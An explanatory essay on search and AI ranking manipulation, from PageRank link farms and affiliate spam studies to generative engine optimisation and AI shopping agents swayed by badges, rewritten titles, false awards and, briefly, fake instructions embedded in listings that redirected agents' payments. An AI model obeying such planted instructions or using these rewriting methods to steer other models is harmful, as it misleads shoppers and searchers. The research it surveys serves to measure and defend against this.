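Early search engines looked for pages containing the words of a query and favoured those where the words were most prominent. In 1998 Brin and Page, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, presented a prototype called Google and described how badly the older method could work even when nobody cheated. For the query "Bill Clinton", one major engine had returned a page with a picture and the words "Bill Clinton Sucks", which matched the query closely because the page contained almost no other text. In November 1997 only one of the four leading commercial engines listed its own search page in the top ten results for its name.

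Cheating was easy because the owner of a page controls every word on it. Suppose an engine ranks shops by how often their pages contain the word "headphones". If a good shop uses it 20 times, a bad shop can outrank it by writing the word 500 times in white letters on a white background, where visitors won't see it. The good shop could do the same, but then the count wouldn't indicate the quality of either shop. Brin and Page reported that engines had largely failed to make use of hidden descriptions of pages, because people abused any text that visitors couldn't see.

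### Links as votes

Brin and Page proposed to judge a web page partly by the links to it on other people's pages, which its owner doesn't write. They compared these links to citations in academic papers. In their measure, PageRank, a link counts for more if the page it is on has a high rank, and for less if that page has many other links.

They explained the measure with an imaginary "random surfer". At each page, the surfer clicks on one of the links at random with a probability of c, usually 0.85. Otherwise he gets bored and jumps to a page picked at random from the whole web. A page's rank is the share of his time that he spends there. If the web has N pages, then

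rank = (1 − c)/N + c × (total of the shares that other pages pass to it)

where each page divides its own rank equally among its links.

The first term comes from the random jumps, and every page gets it regardless of quality. The amount is tiny, but anyone who makes more pages gets more of it. Brin and Page thought the system could become nearly impossible to mislead on purpose if the bored surfer returned to one chosen page or group of pages, but the standard version doesn't work this way.

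### How much a link farm gains

In *Link Spam Alliances*, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005) worked out how a spammer can best exploit the random jumps. The spammer has a link farm, made up of one target page that he wants people to find and k boosting pages that exist only to support it. In the best arrangement, every boosting page links only to the target, and the target links back to the boosting pages.

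Let t be the rank of the target, b the rank of each boosting page, and λ the rank that reaches the target through links from outside the farm. Each boosting page gets a k-th of what the target passes on, and the target gets everything that the boosting pages pass on:

b = ct/k + (1 − c)/N

t = λ + ckb + (1 − c)/N

Substituting the first equation into the second gives t = λ + c²t + (1 − c)(ck + 1)/N, and therefore

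t = λ/(1 − c²) + (ck + 1)/((1 + c)N)

(Here λ already includes the loss from surfers who get bored on the way. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina measure it before that loss, so they write cλ.)

Suppose the target's owner runs a farm of 1,000 boosting pages, and no outside page links to it. With c = 0.85, the target's rank is (851/1.85)/N, or 460/N. If every page on the web has at least one outgoing link, all the ranks add up to 1 and the average is 1/N, so the target has 460 times the average rank.

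The links back to the boosting pages account for much of the target's rank. Without them, the target would have only 128 times the average rank. With them, a surfer who leaves the target lands on a boosting page, whose only link returns him to the target, and he goes back and forth until he gets bored. This multiplies the target's rank, including any that arrives from outside, by 1/(1 − c²), or 3.6.

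The farm's 1,001 pages together have 1,001 times the average page's rank, which is no more than their fair share, but the spammer has concentrated 46% of it on one page. Two spammers with farms of this size can concentrate more if their targets link only to each other instead of to boosting pages. Each target then reaches 851 times the average.

How far a spammer can raise a page's PageRank with a link farm depends mostly on how many pages he has the money and time to create. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina list what he needs as domain fees, hosting, hardware and time, and he needs just as much of each to promote a good page as a bad one. Search engines combine PageRank with other measures, so a link farm doesn't guarantee the top position, but it makes links a less reliable guide to what other people think of a page.

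Links from outside the farm can raise the target page's rank even more, and a spammer may get them by posting on an unmoderated message board. Suppose a popular page has 10,000 times the average rank and 20 links, one of which points to the target. That link adds 425 times the average rank (10,000 × 0.85/20), and the farm multiplies this to about 1,530 times. The spammer would need more than 3,300 extra boosting pages to gain as much.

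### Google's countermeasures

In 2005 Google and other search engines introduced "nofollow", a label that a site can attach to visitors' links so that those links pass on no rank. This reduces λ in the formula above. Google's Panda update of 2011 demoted sites with thin or copied text, and its Penguin update of 2012 demoted sites that had bought or manufactured links. Later updates favoured product reviews that showed signs of real testing, and "helpful content" updates targeted pages written for search engines instead of people. Google can also take a "manual action", in which a human reviewer decides that a site has broken the spam rules and demotes it.

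Site owners adapt to each ranking update, much as the candidates in Frankel and Kartik's model adapt whenever the evaluator re-estimates her weights. But a search engine can also start using signals that nobody has had a reason to game yet, and it doesn't have to announce them.

### A year of searches for the "best" product

By the early 2020s, many people were complaining that Google's results had got worse. The title of Confino's (2024) Fortune article, *It’s the worst quality results on Google I’ve seen*, quotes a web search executive with 14 years in the business. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) noted in *Is Google Getting Worse?* that the evidence had always been anecdotal, and they set out to measure the problem.

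Product reviews are a useful case to study because their writers have an obvious conflict of interest. Many reviews contain affiliate links, which lead to a shop that pays the reviewer a commission for clicks or purchases. A reviewer can earn more by testing products carefully and winning readers' trust, or by getting a careless review to the top of the search results, where readers trust it because of its rank.

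Bevendorff and colleagues took product categories from two public lists, removed those that people don't usually look up reviews for, such as live animals and airplanes, and put "best" in front of the rest. This gave 7,392 queries, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils". They collected the top 20 results for each query from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results. They did this in August 2022, and then about every two weeks from late October 2022 to September 2023. DuckDuckGo's results were so similar to Bing's that the study covers closer to two independent engines than three.

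For comparison, they ran the queries through ChatNoir, a search engine built for research that ranks pages with a standard text-matching formula. It searched a fixed collection of the 200 million most popular web pages. They also examined 79 million English pages from that collection without using a search engine. They counted a page as an affiliate page if it linked to any of nine large affiliate networks, and as a review if its headings contained phrases such as "top picks". In a manual check, the review test was right 79% of the time.

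Finally, they sorted by hand the sites that appeared most often, using categories that included authentic review sites, magazines, shops, "review farms" and "spam" sites. Review farms published many low-effort buying guides alongside some editorial content, and spam sites had only lists that seemed machine-made.

| | Affiliate pages | Review pages | Review farms and spam among the most frequent sites |
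|---|---|---|---|
| Google (through Startpage) | 29% | 54% | 24% |
| Bing | 42% | 59% | 37% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 59% | 45% |
| ChatNoir (text matching) | 18% | 39% | 13% |
| The web collection as a whole | 2.35% | 7% | not measured |

Affiliate pages were about 12 times as common in Google's results as in the web collection, and about 18 times as common in Bing's. Much of this gap reflects what searchers want, because people who search for "best headphones" are looking for reviews, and most web pages aren't reviews. A fairer comparison is the number of affiliate pages per 100 review pages, which was 54 for Google, 46 for ChatNoir, 71 for Bing and 34 for the web collection. These ratios are rough because some affiliate pages aren't reviews. On this measure, Google did only a little worse than ChatNoir's plain text matching, and Bing did much worse.

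The highest share of search results using affiliate marketing in the paper's table is 42%, so the data don't support the abstract's claim that a majority of all results use it. The claim is more plausible for the reviews among those results.

ChatNoir returned the least spam even though it ranks pages by text matching, which spammers defeated in the 1990s. One possible explanation, according to Bevendorff and colleagues, is that spammers optimise their pages for Google and Bing, and ChatNoir ignores many of the features they work on. ChatNoir has few users, so nobody gains by gaming it. If Google switched to the same formula, spammers would start repeating keywords again. ChatNoir's results had less spam but weren't obviously more useful. Half of the sites it returned most often were shops, and none was an authentic review site.

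### Why a correlation of −0.99 says little about one page

Bevendorff and colleagues found that pages nearer the top of Google's and Bing's results had more affiliate links. The correlation between position and the number of links was −0.99, with position 1 being the top. Pages nearer the top were also longer, easier to read and more repetitive, and had more headings for the amount of text.

These correlations are between averages. For each of the 20 positions, the researchers averaged a feature over all the pages that had appeared there, then compared the 20 averages. Averaging so many pages cancels out the differences between individual pages, so even a slight trend looks like a nearly perfect line.

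Suppose each step up the results adds 0.2 affiliate links on average, which is close to what the study found for Google. Pages at position 1 would then average about four more links than pages at position 20. If pages at the same position typically differed from their average by eight links, the correlation between position and the average number of links would still be almost −1, but across individual pages it would be only about −0.14, and position would explain 2% of the variation in links. A page's number of affiliate links would therefore be little help in guessing its position. Bevendorff and colleagues give the same warning about their charts, and when they tried to predict position from a page's features, the fitted line was nearly flat.

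The trend doesn't show that affiliate links raise a page's ranking either. Owners who expect a page to rank well have more reason to put affiliate links on it, and owners who earn commission can afford more SEO.

An affiliate link does not make a review bad. Bevendorff and colleagues class Wirecutter, the New York Times' review site, as authentic, and it earns commission too. Repetition is also a doubtful sign of poor quality. They measured it partly by the share of distinct words in a text, which normally falls as a text gets longer, and the top pages were longer. Their best evidence of low quality comes from sorting sites by hand. Every page they inspected with more than 100 affiliate links came from a spam site. But the two people who sorted the sites disagreed on about a quarter of them, often over whether a site was a magazine or a review farm, and gave the site the benefit of the doubt.

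A high position was still somewhat informative, since pages nearer the top were more likely to be reviews, which is what searchers were looking for. The engines were good at finding pages on the right subject, but such pages can still be useless to a buyer. Bevendorff and colleagues point out that search researchers usually test their systems on the relevance of results, which leaves room for spam that is relevant but unhelpful.

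A study of medical websites by Schultheiß and others suggests that gaming may remove even more information than this. The more heavily a site was optimised for search engines, the less expert its readers thought it was. If weaker sites optimise more, quality and gaming ability are negatively correlated, which is the worst case in Frankel and Kartik's model.

### What the ranking updates changed

Google made eleven substantial updates during the study. A helpful-content update in August 2022 and a product-review update in September had the largest combined effect. Several spam sites disappeared, and the number of affiliate links on the most link-heavy pages fell sharply. Smaller drops followed updates in February and April 2023. Between updates, affiliate pages slowly recovered.

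Review farms came back more often than outright spam sites, most of which had stopped working by the end of the study. The spam sites often started as apparently genuine review sites and later switched to mass-produced pages of copied Amazon search results, a change that a single check would miss. Old copies in the Internet Archive suggest that some had been ordinary sites until someone bought or hijacked them, gaining the reputation the sites had earned.

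Bing changed the most. Between February and August 2023, the number of affiliate links on its most link-heavy pages fell by almost 70%, from a much higher level than Google's. Bing says less about its updates than Google does, and the researchers couldn't tell whether it had acted against spam or benefited when Google's updates drove some of the spammers out of business.

Bevendorff and colleagues concluded that search engines were in a constant struggle with spammers and seemed to be losing. They also wrote that Google's results seemed to have improved somewhat since the study began. Most people heard only the negative finding. The first news report, from 404 Media, was titled *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find*. After other outlets followed, Search Engine Roundtable (2024) objected that the paper said Google had got better. Google replied that its results had improved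 during the study.

The reply is accurate about affiliate spam, but the measured improvement depends heavily on the starting point. The researchers collected data only once before the two big updates of August and September 2022, so most of the improvement since the start is the drop after that first collection. The study has no data from before August 2022, so it can't show whether Google was better or worse in 2023 than in 2015.

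### Renting a good site's reputation

Magazines were the sites that most often entered Google's top 30 for the first time. Bevendorff and colleagues took this as a hint that a magazine can make good money from a separate section of low-quality reviews. In a related practice, which the search trade calls "parasite SEO", an outside company supplies pages to a well-known site, where they rank higher than they would on a site of their own.

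This works because a search engine has little data on a new page and has to rate it partly by the site it appears on. Suppose a newspaper has 1,000 pages of its own, 90% of them useful, and rents out a section of 100 review pages, 40% of them useful. An engine that rates the site as a whole will estimate that 85% of its pages are useful. That estimate is slightly too low for the newspaper's own pages and more than twice the true figure for the rented ones.

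Google introduced a policy against "site reputation abuse" in March 2024 and widened it that November. The policy covers third-party content that a site publishes mainly because of the ranking signals the site has earned with its own content, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Won't Enforce Its Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions In Europe* (2026). Google enforces the policy with manual actions against the offending section, and the rest of the site keeps its position. In *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024), Google warns owners that moving a penalised section to another part of the same domain doesn't solve the problem and may lead to broader penalties.

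Publishers objected that Google was punishing ordinary business. News organisations routinely earn money from sponsored sections and affiliate reviews, and a manual action could remove one of these from search almost overnight (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*). According to The Current, the European Commission had seen signs of pages falling so far down the results that they became practically invisible.

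On 13 November 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into Google's anti-spam policy (Berry, 2025, *EU launches Google probe over news site suppression claim*). It acted under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest online platforms that allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Tech Policy Press explains that the law requires Google to give businesses fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access to its search engine, and to apply the same standard to its rankings. The Commission said the policy appeared to affect "a common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites and content" (quoted in JURIST, 2025, *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy*). Google called the investigation misguided.

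Both sides were partly right, because whether a page violates the policy depends on why it is on the site, not on how useful it is. In the newspaper example, demoting the whole rented section removes 60 useless pages and 40 useful ones. Leaving it alone gives all 100 a reputation that most of them don't deserve. A search engine that evaluated the section separately from the rest of the site would eventually detect that 40% of its pages are useful and could rank it accordingly.

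Google moved towards this third option in Europe. Reuters' *Google offers changes to Search spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026) reported in May that Google had offered the Commission changes that spring. Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) then announced that from 30 August, manual actions under the policy would no longer affect results for searches in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google may instead separate a section from the rest of its site there so that, over time, it ranks independently. The penalties continue elsewhere. Eligible sites that ask Google to reconsider a manual action can also take the dispute to mediation.

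A Commission spokesman welcomed what he called the "repeal" of a policy that had "unfairly penalised publishers" and said that the Commission would monitor how Google applied the new one, according to Outlook Business' *Google Tweaks Search Spam Rules In Europe After EU Antitrust Probe*. Google said that too broad a reading of the law could stop it from dealing with real threats to its results, and that searchers in the area would go without this protection against spam.

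The harm to European searchers will depend on how quickly Google separates a rented section from its host site. If this takes months, a company could earn its commissions before the section's rank falls, then rent space on another well-known site. Spammers replaced their own sites in this way during Bevendorff and colleagues' study.

The split between regions makes this possible to test. Someone could run the same product queries from Paris and New York every two weeks and track the rankings of sections that Google has penalised. Results differ between countries for other reasons too, so the test would also need to track similar sections without a penalty. If the penalised sections rise in Paris relative to the unpenalised ones and then fall back, the time they take to fall would show how long a host site's reputation can keep a page's ranking up.

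## Optimising pages for AI-generated answers

A search engine gives users a list of links to choose from. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above Google's search results) instead write an answer that cites a few pages and may recommend a single product. Researchers call such systems generative engines. Users who read no further use a citation or mention in the answer as a proxy for quality, so publishers have a reason to compete for one. Optimising pages for this purpose is usually called generative engine optimisation (GEO).

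### How a page gets into an answer

A generative engine either answers from what its model learned in training or searches the web first. If it searches, it often splits the question into several queries. In a guide for website owners, Google gives the example of someone who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model might search for "best herbicides for lawns" and "how to prevent weeds in lawn", and Google's ordinary ranking systems find pages for each query. The model then uses those pages to write an answer and links to some of them.

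A publisher can make an engine more likely to retrieve her page by matching it to likely queries. If the page is also easy to quote, the model may choose it over the other retrieved pages. She can also supply definitions or figures that end up in the answer. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) found that the pages with the most influence on answers were longer and more likely to contain such material.

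Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, writes the chance of a citation as a product:

chance of citation = chance that the engine searches × chance that it then retrieves the page × chance that it cites a retrieved page

If these chances are 80%, 10% and 30%, the overall chance is 2.4%. A rewrite that raises the third to 42% raises the overall chance to about 3.4%. But if the new wording also lowers the chance that the engine retrieves the page from 10% to 7%, the overall chance falls to just under 2.4%, and the publisher has gained nothing.

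### The experiment that introduced GEO

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) named the practice in their paper *GEO*. They collected 10,000 questions and the top five Google results for each, and used 1,000 of the questions for testing. For each test question, they picked one of the five pages at random and had a language model rewrite it in nine ways, such as by adding quotations, adding statistics or repeating keywords. GPT-3.5 then answered the question from the five pages, once with the original page and once with each rewrite.

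Their main measure of a page's visibility is the share of the answer's words that are in sentences citing it, with earlier sentences counting for more. If an answer has four sentences of equal length, each citing a different page, every sentence after the first counts for about 22% less than the one before. The first page then has 35% of the visibility and the last has 17%.

Without a rewrite, the chosen page had 19.3% of the visibility on average. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41%, and adding statistics raised it to 25.2%. Repeating keywords, an old SEO trick, lowered it to 17.7%. The paper's claim that GEO can raise visibility "by up to 40%" comes from these results. Martinez notes that people often repeat it as a promise that a page will rank highly in ChatGPT, although the engine in the experiment was always given the page.

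Visibility does not measure quality either. One rewrite of a page about robots and jobs added "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade", and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%. It would have risen equally whether the figure was true or invented, and Martinez points out that the experiment had no strong check on whether added material was true.

When Aggarwal and colleagues optimised all five pages at once by adding citations, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115% in visibility and the top page lost 30%. They welcomed this as a chance for small websites to compete with large companies. But if Google's order reflected quality at all, the rewriting also moved attention from better pages to worse ones. The experiment can't show which effect was larger, because nobody rated the pages for quality.

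### Later tests

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of rewriting on about 1,900 queries in six areas, including news, shopping and video games. By Martinez's count, only three of 54 combinations of method and area brought a significant improvement. Moving a page higher in the list that the model received, as ordinary SEO tries to do, helped much more. The gains also shrank as more publishers used the same method. Martinez also reports that in SAGEO Arena, a test that included the retrieval step, rewriting the body of a page made the engine about 6% less likely to cite it.

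Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, collected 158,099 answers that ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity gave to commercial questions. In their main dataset, pages with a block of frequently asked questions, which GEO consultants often recommend, had 18% more citations than pages without one. But among pages on the same website, those with the block had 3% fewer citations, a difference that was not statistically significant. Popular websites use these blocks more often and get more citations for other reasons. Summary boxes, author details and structured data (labels that tell machines what a page contains) also lost their apparent benefit in the same-website comparison.

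Pages whose titles and paragraphs matched the questions people asked got more citations. For ChatGPT, though, a page's own properties explained only 2.8% of the variation in citations within a website, while whether ChatGPT's search retrieved the page explained 32%. ChatGPT also named brands from memory, and 46% of its brand mentions had no supporting page. These comparisons are observational, so some other difference between the pages may have mattered.

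Rewriting had a much larger effect in a controlled test on commercial engines. For *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) invented 80 brands and published six product pages for each. Each brand's products had identical specifications and almost identical prices, but five of the six pages had descriptions and reviews rewritten using different GEO methods. They gave the links to ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini and asked each to rank the six products. The table shows the average rank, from 1 (best) to 6, and the number of rewritten descriptions, out of 80, that an automated checker flagged for numbers the specifications did not support.

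| Version of the page | ChatGPT | Grok | Gemini | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.3 | 5.8 | 4.9 | not checked |
| CORE | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1 |
| E-GEO | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2 |
| Statistics Addition | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 80 |
| AgenticGEO | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3 |
| C-SEO | 4.1 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0 |

CORE, a method that repeatedly revises a text according to how a model ranks it, took first place for 66% to 76% of the brands, compared with 17% expected by chance. The products were the same, so a shopper who relied on these rankings would have learned only which seller had the best rewriting method.

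CORE's result probably overstates what an ordinary seller could achieve. Kong and colleagues had tuned it on ChatGPT's rankings of some of the same products, and the engines didn't have to find the pages themselves. The rankings were also unstable. With equal prices, CORE won 82.5% of the time on Gemini when the links were in random order, but only 24% in one fixed order and 29% in its reverse. If only link order mattered, the random-order result should have fallen between those two. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 received the same texts directly instead of as web pages, it preferred the originals and ranked CORE last on average.

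### Whether optimised pages are worse sources

Statistics Addition gives the clearest sign that GEO can reward worse information. Its instructions permitted hypothetical data, and the checker flagged all 80 of its descriptions. One included an "18% improvement in heat retention" that the specifications did not support. On average, these pages still ranked above the originals on all three engines. Sellers didn't need to invent numbers to benefit, since E-GEO did slightly better with only two flagged descriptions. The checker looked only at numbers, so it would have missed other false claims.

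*GEO-Flag* (2026) examined web pages that it had detected as optimised and estimates that more than 65% of the links they cite as sources have low verifiability. This would show that optimised pages are worse only if the share were lower on ordinary pages about the same subjects.

To learn whether GEO has made AI answers less reliable, researchers would need to rate the sources cited for the same questions before and after publishers started using it. No known study has done this. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) measures answer quality as well as visibility, but a faithful and well-written answer can still rely on a poor source. Martinez cites an audit by Vykopal and others in which 71% to 86% of sources were credible, depending on the assistant and the topic. The audit can't show how many of the other sources were cited because of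 GEO.

### The hot-dog champion

In early 2026 the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his own website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He ranked himself first and cited a made-up championship in South Dakota. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), the page took him 20 minutes to write. Within a day Gemini, AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, but Claude was not.

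Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data showed practically no searches for the topic, which made it easy to dominate. Hardly anybody else had a reason to write about it. A false page about the best headphones has to compete with thousands of others, and the model may detect that they contradict it. Germain's page was probably the only close match for his question, and a ranking system can only choose among existing pages.

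Models also seem to be poor at detecting thin evidence. Martinez describes experiments by Wan and others in which models strongly favoured pages that closely matched the question, often over pages with signs of credibility such as scientific references. *GEOHunter* (2026), which traces articles from an organised GEO network into AI answers, mentions scarce information as one proposed reason why assistants repeat low-quality sources.

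One joke page can't show how often this happens, or whether Claude is generally harder to fool. But many serious questions have few good sources too, such as which small company makes the best software for a specialised trade. A company that wants to be the answer to such a question may have to outrank only a few pages.

### Companies that rank themselves first

Some companies publish a list of the best firms in their field and put themselves at the top. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on online marketing, reports that by May 2025 search specialists had noticed AI Overviews citing such lists as authoritative. Lily Ray, who works on search at Amsive, called the tactic "remarkably simple". PPC Land gives no figures for how common it is.

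A company's first place on its own list is no evidence of quality, because a bad company can put itself there as easily as a good one. If ten payroll firms each publish a list and an engine relies on one of them, its recommendation depends on which list it retrieves. The lower places may be slightly more informative, since a firm has less to gain from misranking its rivals, though it may leave out the strongest one. An engine could therefore get some use out of these lists if it ignored where each firm ranked itself.

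### Google's rules since May 2026

On 15 May 2026 Google changed the opening definition in its spam policies. Schwartz quotes both versions in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. The old one defined spam as techniques "used to deceive users or manipulate our Search systems into ranking content highly". The new one uses the phrase "featuring content prominently" and adds "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as an example.

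The change applies the existing rules to AI Overviews and to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Sites that break them may rank lower or disappear from the results. The rules cover only Google Search, so they wouldn't stop ChatGPT from repeating a page like Germain's. Google also has to detect violations to enforce the rules, and ready-made filters may be little help with false pages that read like ordinary articles. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (Zheng, Zhao and Yang, 2026) found that three such filters reduced the success rate of pages rewritten to distort information by at most 5.7%.

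Google (2026) announced its guide for website owners on the same day. The guide recommends original, useful content, such as a review based on first-hand experience, and says ordinary SEO still matters because the AI features use the same index and ranking systems. It says owners don't need to create special files for AI systems, split pages into small pieces, rewrite text for AI, or add extra structured data. Google has an interest in discouraging people from trying to influence its results, but Chen and Koudas' findings support its advice on structured data.

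As with Google's policy on rented sections, the line between optimisation and spam often depends on purpose. A gardening site may add a section on herbicides to its page about weeds because readers want one. If it creates a separate page for every query the model might generate, mainly to influence rankings or AI answers, the guide counts this as "scaled content abuse". The site may use the same keyword research and writing tools in both cases.

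Google's policies do not mention lists in which a company ranks itself first. Such a list could still break them if it were one of hundreds of mass-produced pages or gave deliberately false information about a business. Mentions on other people's sites are also a grey area. Paying for links that improve a page's ranking is against the rules, but the guide says only that seeking "inauthentic" mentions "isn't as helpful as it might seem". PPC Land treats this passage as part of the spam policies, which would make it a prohibition. It also reports that Ray asked whether the passage covered paid mentions.

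Martinez proposes four tests that depend less on guessing the publisher's motives. The rewrite must preserve the facts, the evidence must be genuine, the page must not contain hidden instructions to the model, and it must disclose its commercial purpose and treat competitors fairly. Germain's page and most of the Statistics Addition pages would fail the second test. A company's list could pass if it stated who wrote it and why the company came first.

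But a page can pass all four tests and still make the engine's ranking less informative. If a seller describes her product truthfully in a style that the model ranks higher, it may move ahead of an identical or slightly better product.

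## AI shopping agents that read badges and listings

Unlike an engine that only writes an answer, an AI shopping agent opens a shop's website, compares the listings and places the order, so its user may never see the other products. In September 2025, OpenAI announced a service for buying inside ChatGPT. Shopping agents judge products by much the same signs as human shoppers do: the price, the star rating, the number of reviews, the seller's description and perhaps a badge.

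### What an "Overall Pick" badge is worth

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop called ACES to measure what influences an AI agent's choice of product. Its page shows eight products of one kind, such as staplers or washing machines, in two rows of four. The agent gets a screenshot and an instruction to pick something that would suit a typical person. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

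For each of eight kinds of product, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the products' positions and randomly changed the prices, ratings and review counts. They also marked one to four products "Sponsored", gave one of the rest an "Overall Pick" badge, which looks like an endorsement by the shop, and put a notice such as "Only 3 remaining" on another. Because they assigned the badge at random, products with it were no better on average than the others, so any extra purchases must have come from the badge.

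The researchers then fitted a conditional logit model. In this model, a product's score is the sum of its features' weights, and the chance that the agent picks the product is proportional to e^score. A feature with weight β therefore multiplies the product's odds of being picked by e^β. For Claude Sonnet 4, the badge has a weight of 1.060, so it multiplies the odds by 2.89. For a product with a 10% chance of being picked, the badge would raise the odds from 0.111 to 0.321, which is a 24.3% chance.

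| Model | Weight of the badge | A 10% chance becomes | Price rise that cancels the badge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.060 | 24.3% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.802 | 19.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.897 | 42.6% | 138% |

According to the last column, Claude Sonnet 4 would be as likely to pick a $20 lamp without the badge as the same lamp with the badge at $38. The experiment rarely raised prices that much, so these figures are extrapolations.

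Not every label made the agents more likely to pick a product. For a product with a 10% chance of being picked, a "Sponsored" tag lowered that chance to between 8% and 9%, while an extra 0.1 stars raised it to between 15% and 20%. The low-stock notice had no clear effect on two of the models and a negative one on Gemini. Position had a large effect that differed by model. GPT-4.1 picked products in the left-hand column much more often, while Claude Sonnet 4 more often picked those in the two middle columns.

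The badge still influenced the agents when they received a plain list of product data instead of a screenshot, but it influenced them less when their instructions were to ignore position and put price first. Users who state what they want may therefore reduce their agents' reliance on badges.

### Relying on a badge that may mean nothing

In ACES, the badge had a likelihood ratio of 1, because good and bad products were equally likely to get it. The agents had no information that would reveal this. On a real marketplace the badge may go mostly to better products, and an agent would then be right to rely on it. ACES measures how much the agents rely on the badge, but not how informative real badges are.

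Suppose Gemini 2.5 Flash finds eight products equally attractive, and then one of them gets the badge. The chance that Gemini picks that product rises from 12.5% to 49%. Suppose also that half of the other seven are good. If 90% of badge holders are good, the badge raises the chance that Gemini buys a good product from 55% to about 70%. If the shop sells its badge to anyone and only 30% of holders are good, the badge lowers that chance from about 48% to 40%. The badge's weight in the table would be the same in both cases.

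That weight shows how much a seller can gain from the badge. If a badge lets her charge 65% more without losing customers, she has a strong reason to get one, honestly or not, and the shop has a reason to charge her for it.

### Rewriting the listing

Allouah and colleagues also tested what a seller could gain by changing a listing's text. They first recorded how often each agent bought each product in 200 trials. They then picked one product at random, gave GPT-4.1 its features and the sales figures, and asked for a better title. They told the model not to invent features or add irrelevant keywords.

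In 200 more trials with the new title, the product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The change was statistically significant in only 25% of the combinations of product category and model, but some of those gains were above 20 points.

One of the new titles was for a desk pad. The old title began with "Leather Desk Pad Protector" and said later that the pad was non-slip and waterproof. The new title moved these words forward and added "Large". With GPT-4.1 as the buyer, the pad's share rose by 21.8 percentage points, while several rival mouse pads lost share. The same title raised the pad's share by 5.3 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and produced no significant gain with Gemini.

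The pad was the same as before, so its larger share can't reflect higher quality. The new title contained nothing false, though, and a clearer title may help an agent find a product that suits its user. Only one of the eight sellers rewrote her title in each test. If all of them had, much of the gain might have cancelled out, as it did in *C-SEO Bench* when more publishers used the same method.

Sellers can also add claims about popularity or expert approval for free. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the effect of such claims in money. They showed a model two pairs of headphones or two coffee machines with matching prices, ratings and specifications, and added one sentence to one of them, such as "Recommended by audio experts." They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time.

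At equal prices, six of the claims looked about equally powerful, because the model chose the product with the claim at least 95% of the time. In the price test, however, the weakest of the six was worth 1.6% of the price and the strongest 21.4%, or $1.60 and $21.40 on $100 headphones. An audit that only counts choices would miss this difference.

One of the most effective sentences said that 9 out of 10 buyers keep the product. Models preferred that product to a rival whose listing said that 1 out of 10 buyers returns it, although the two sentences give the same information. The other claims are harder to judge, since a true statement that 10,000 people chose a product is some evidence in its favour. But a bad seller can write that sentence as easily as a good one, and the model could not check it. Buecheler and colleagues ran their full set of tests on GPT-4o, an old model by 2026.

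### False awards in a simulated market

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested how AI agents respond to claims known to be false. They built a simulated market in which agents represent both customers and businesses. A customer's agent searches for a Mexican restaurant or a building contractor, exchanges messages with several businesses, receives offers and pays for one.

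Some restaurants had ordinary descriptions, while others claimed to be in the Michelin Guide, to have a James Beard Award nomination, and to use certified organic ingredients. In a second version, these restaurants claimed to have 50,000 satisfied customers and quoted invented reviews, and in a third they warned of food poisoning at competing restaurants. The researchers recorded how many payments the restaurants making these claims received.

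Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost completely unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted the false awards and reviews fairly well. Two small, openly available models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, paid more to the businesses that used them. Descriptions containing fake instructions to the agent were more dangerous, and often redirected every payment on the most vulnerable models.

The published accounts disagree about some of the models. The paper lists GPT-4o among the models that false claims could sway, but Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a summary on the company's website, mentions only the two small models as vulnerable to them. The summary also names Claude Sonnet 4 as the fully resistant model, and one of its captions describes GPT-4.1 as much more vulnerable than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both accounts support a gap between the best models and the small ones, but they are a poor basis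 for ranking the best models.

No business in these tests had a genuine award, so the tests could not distinguish a model that recognises false awards from one that ignores all awards. A model that ignores all awards would have looked perfectly resistant, but in a real city it would miss useful information about which restaurants are good. To tell these models apart, a test would need both true and false awards and some way for the agent to check them, such as a copy of the guide.

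The two experiments are weak evidence that stronger models take into account who is endorsing a product. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the shop's own badge more weight than any other model in ACES did, yet it was not swayed by awards that restaurants claimed for themselves. This would be a sensible distinction, but the tasks differed in too many other ways to establish that the source of the endorsement explains the results.

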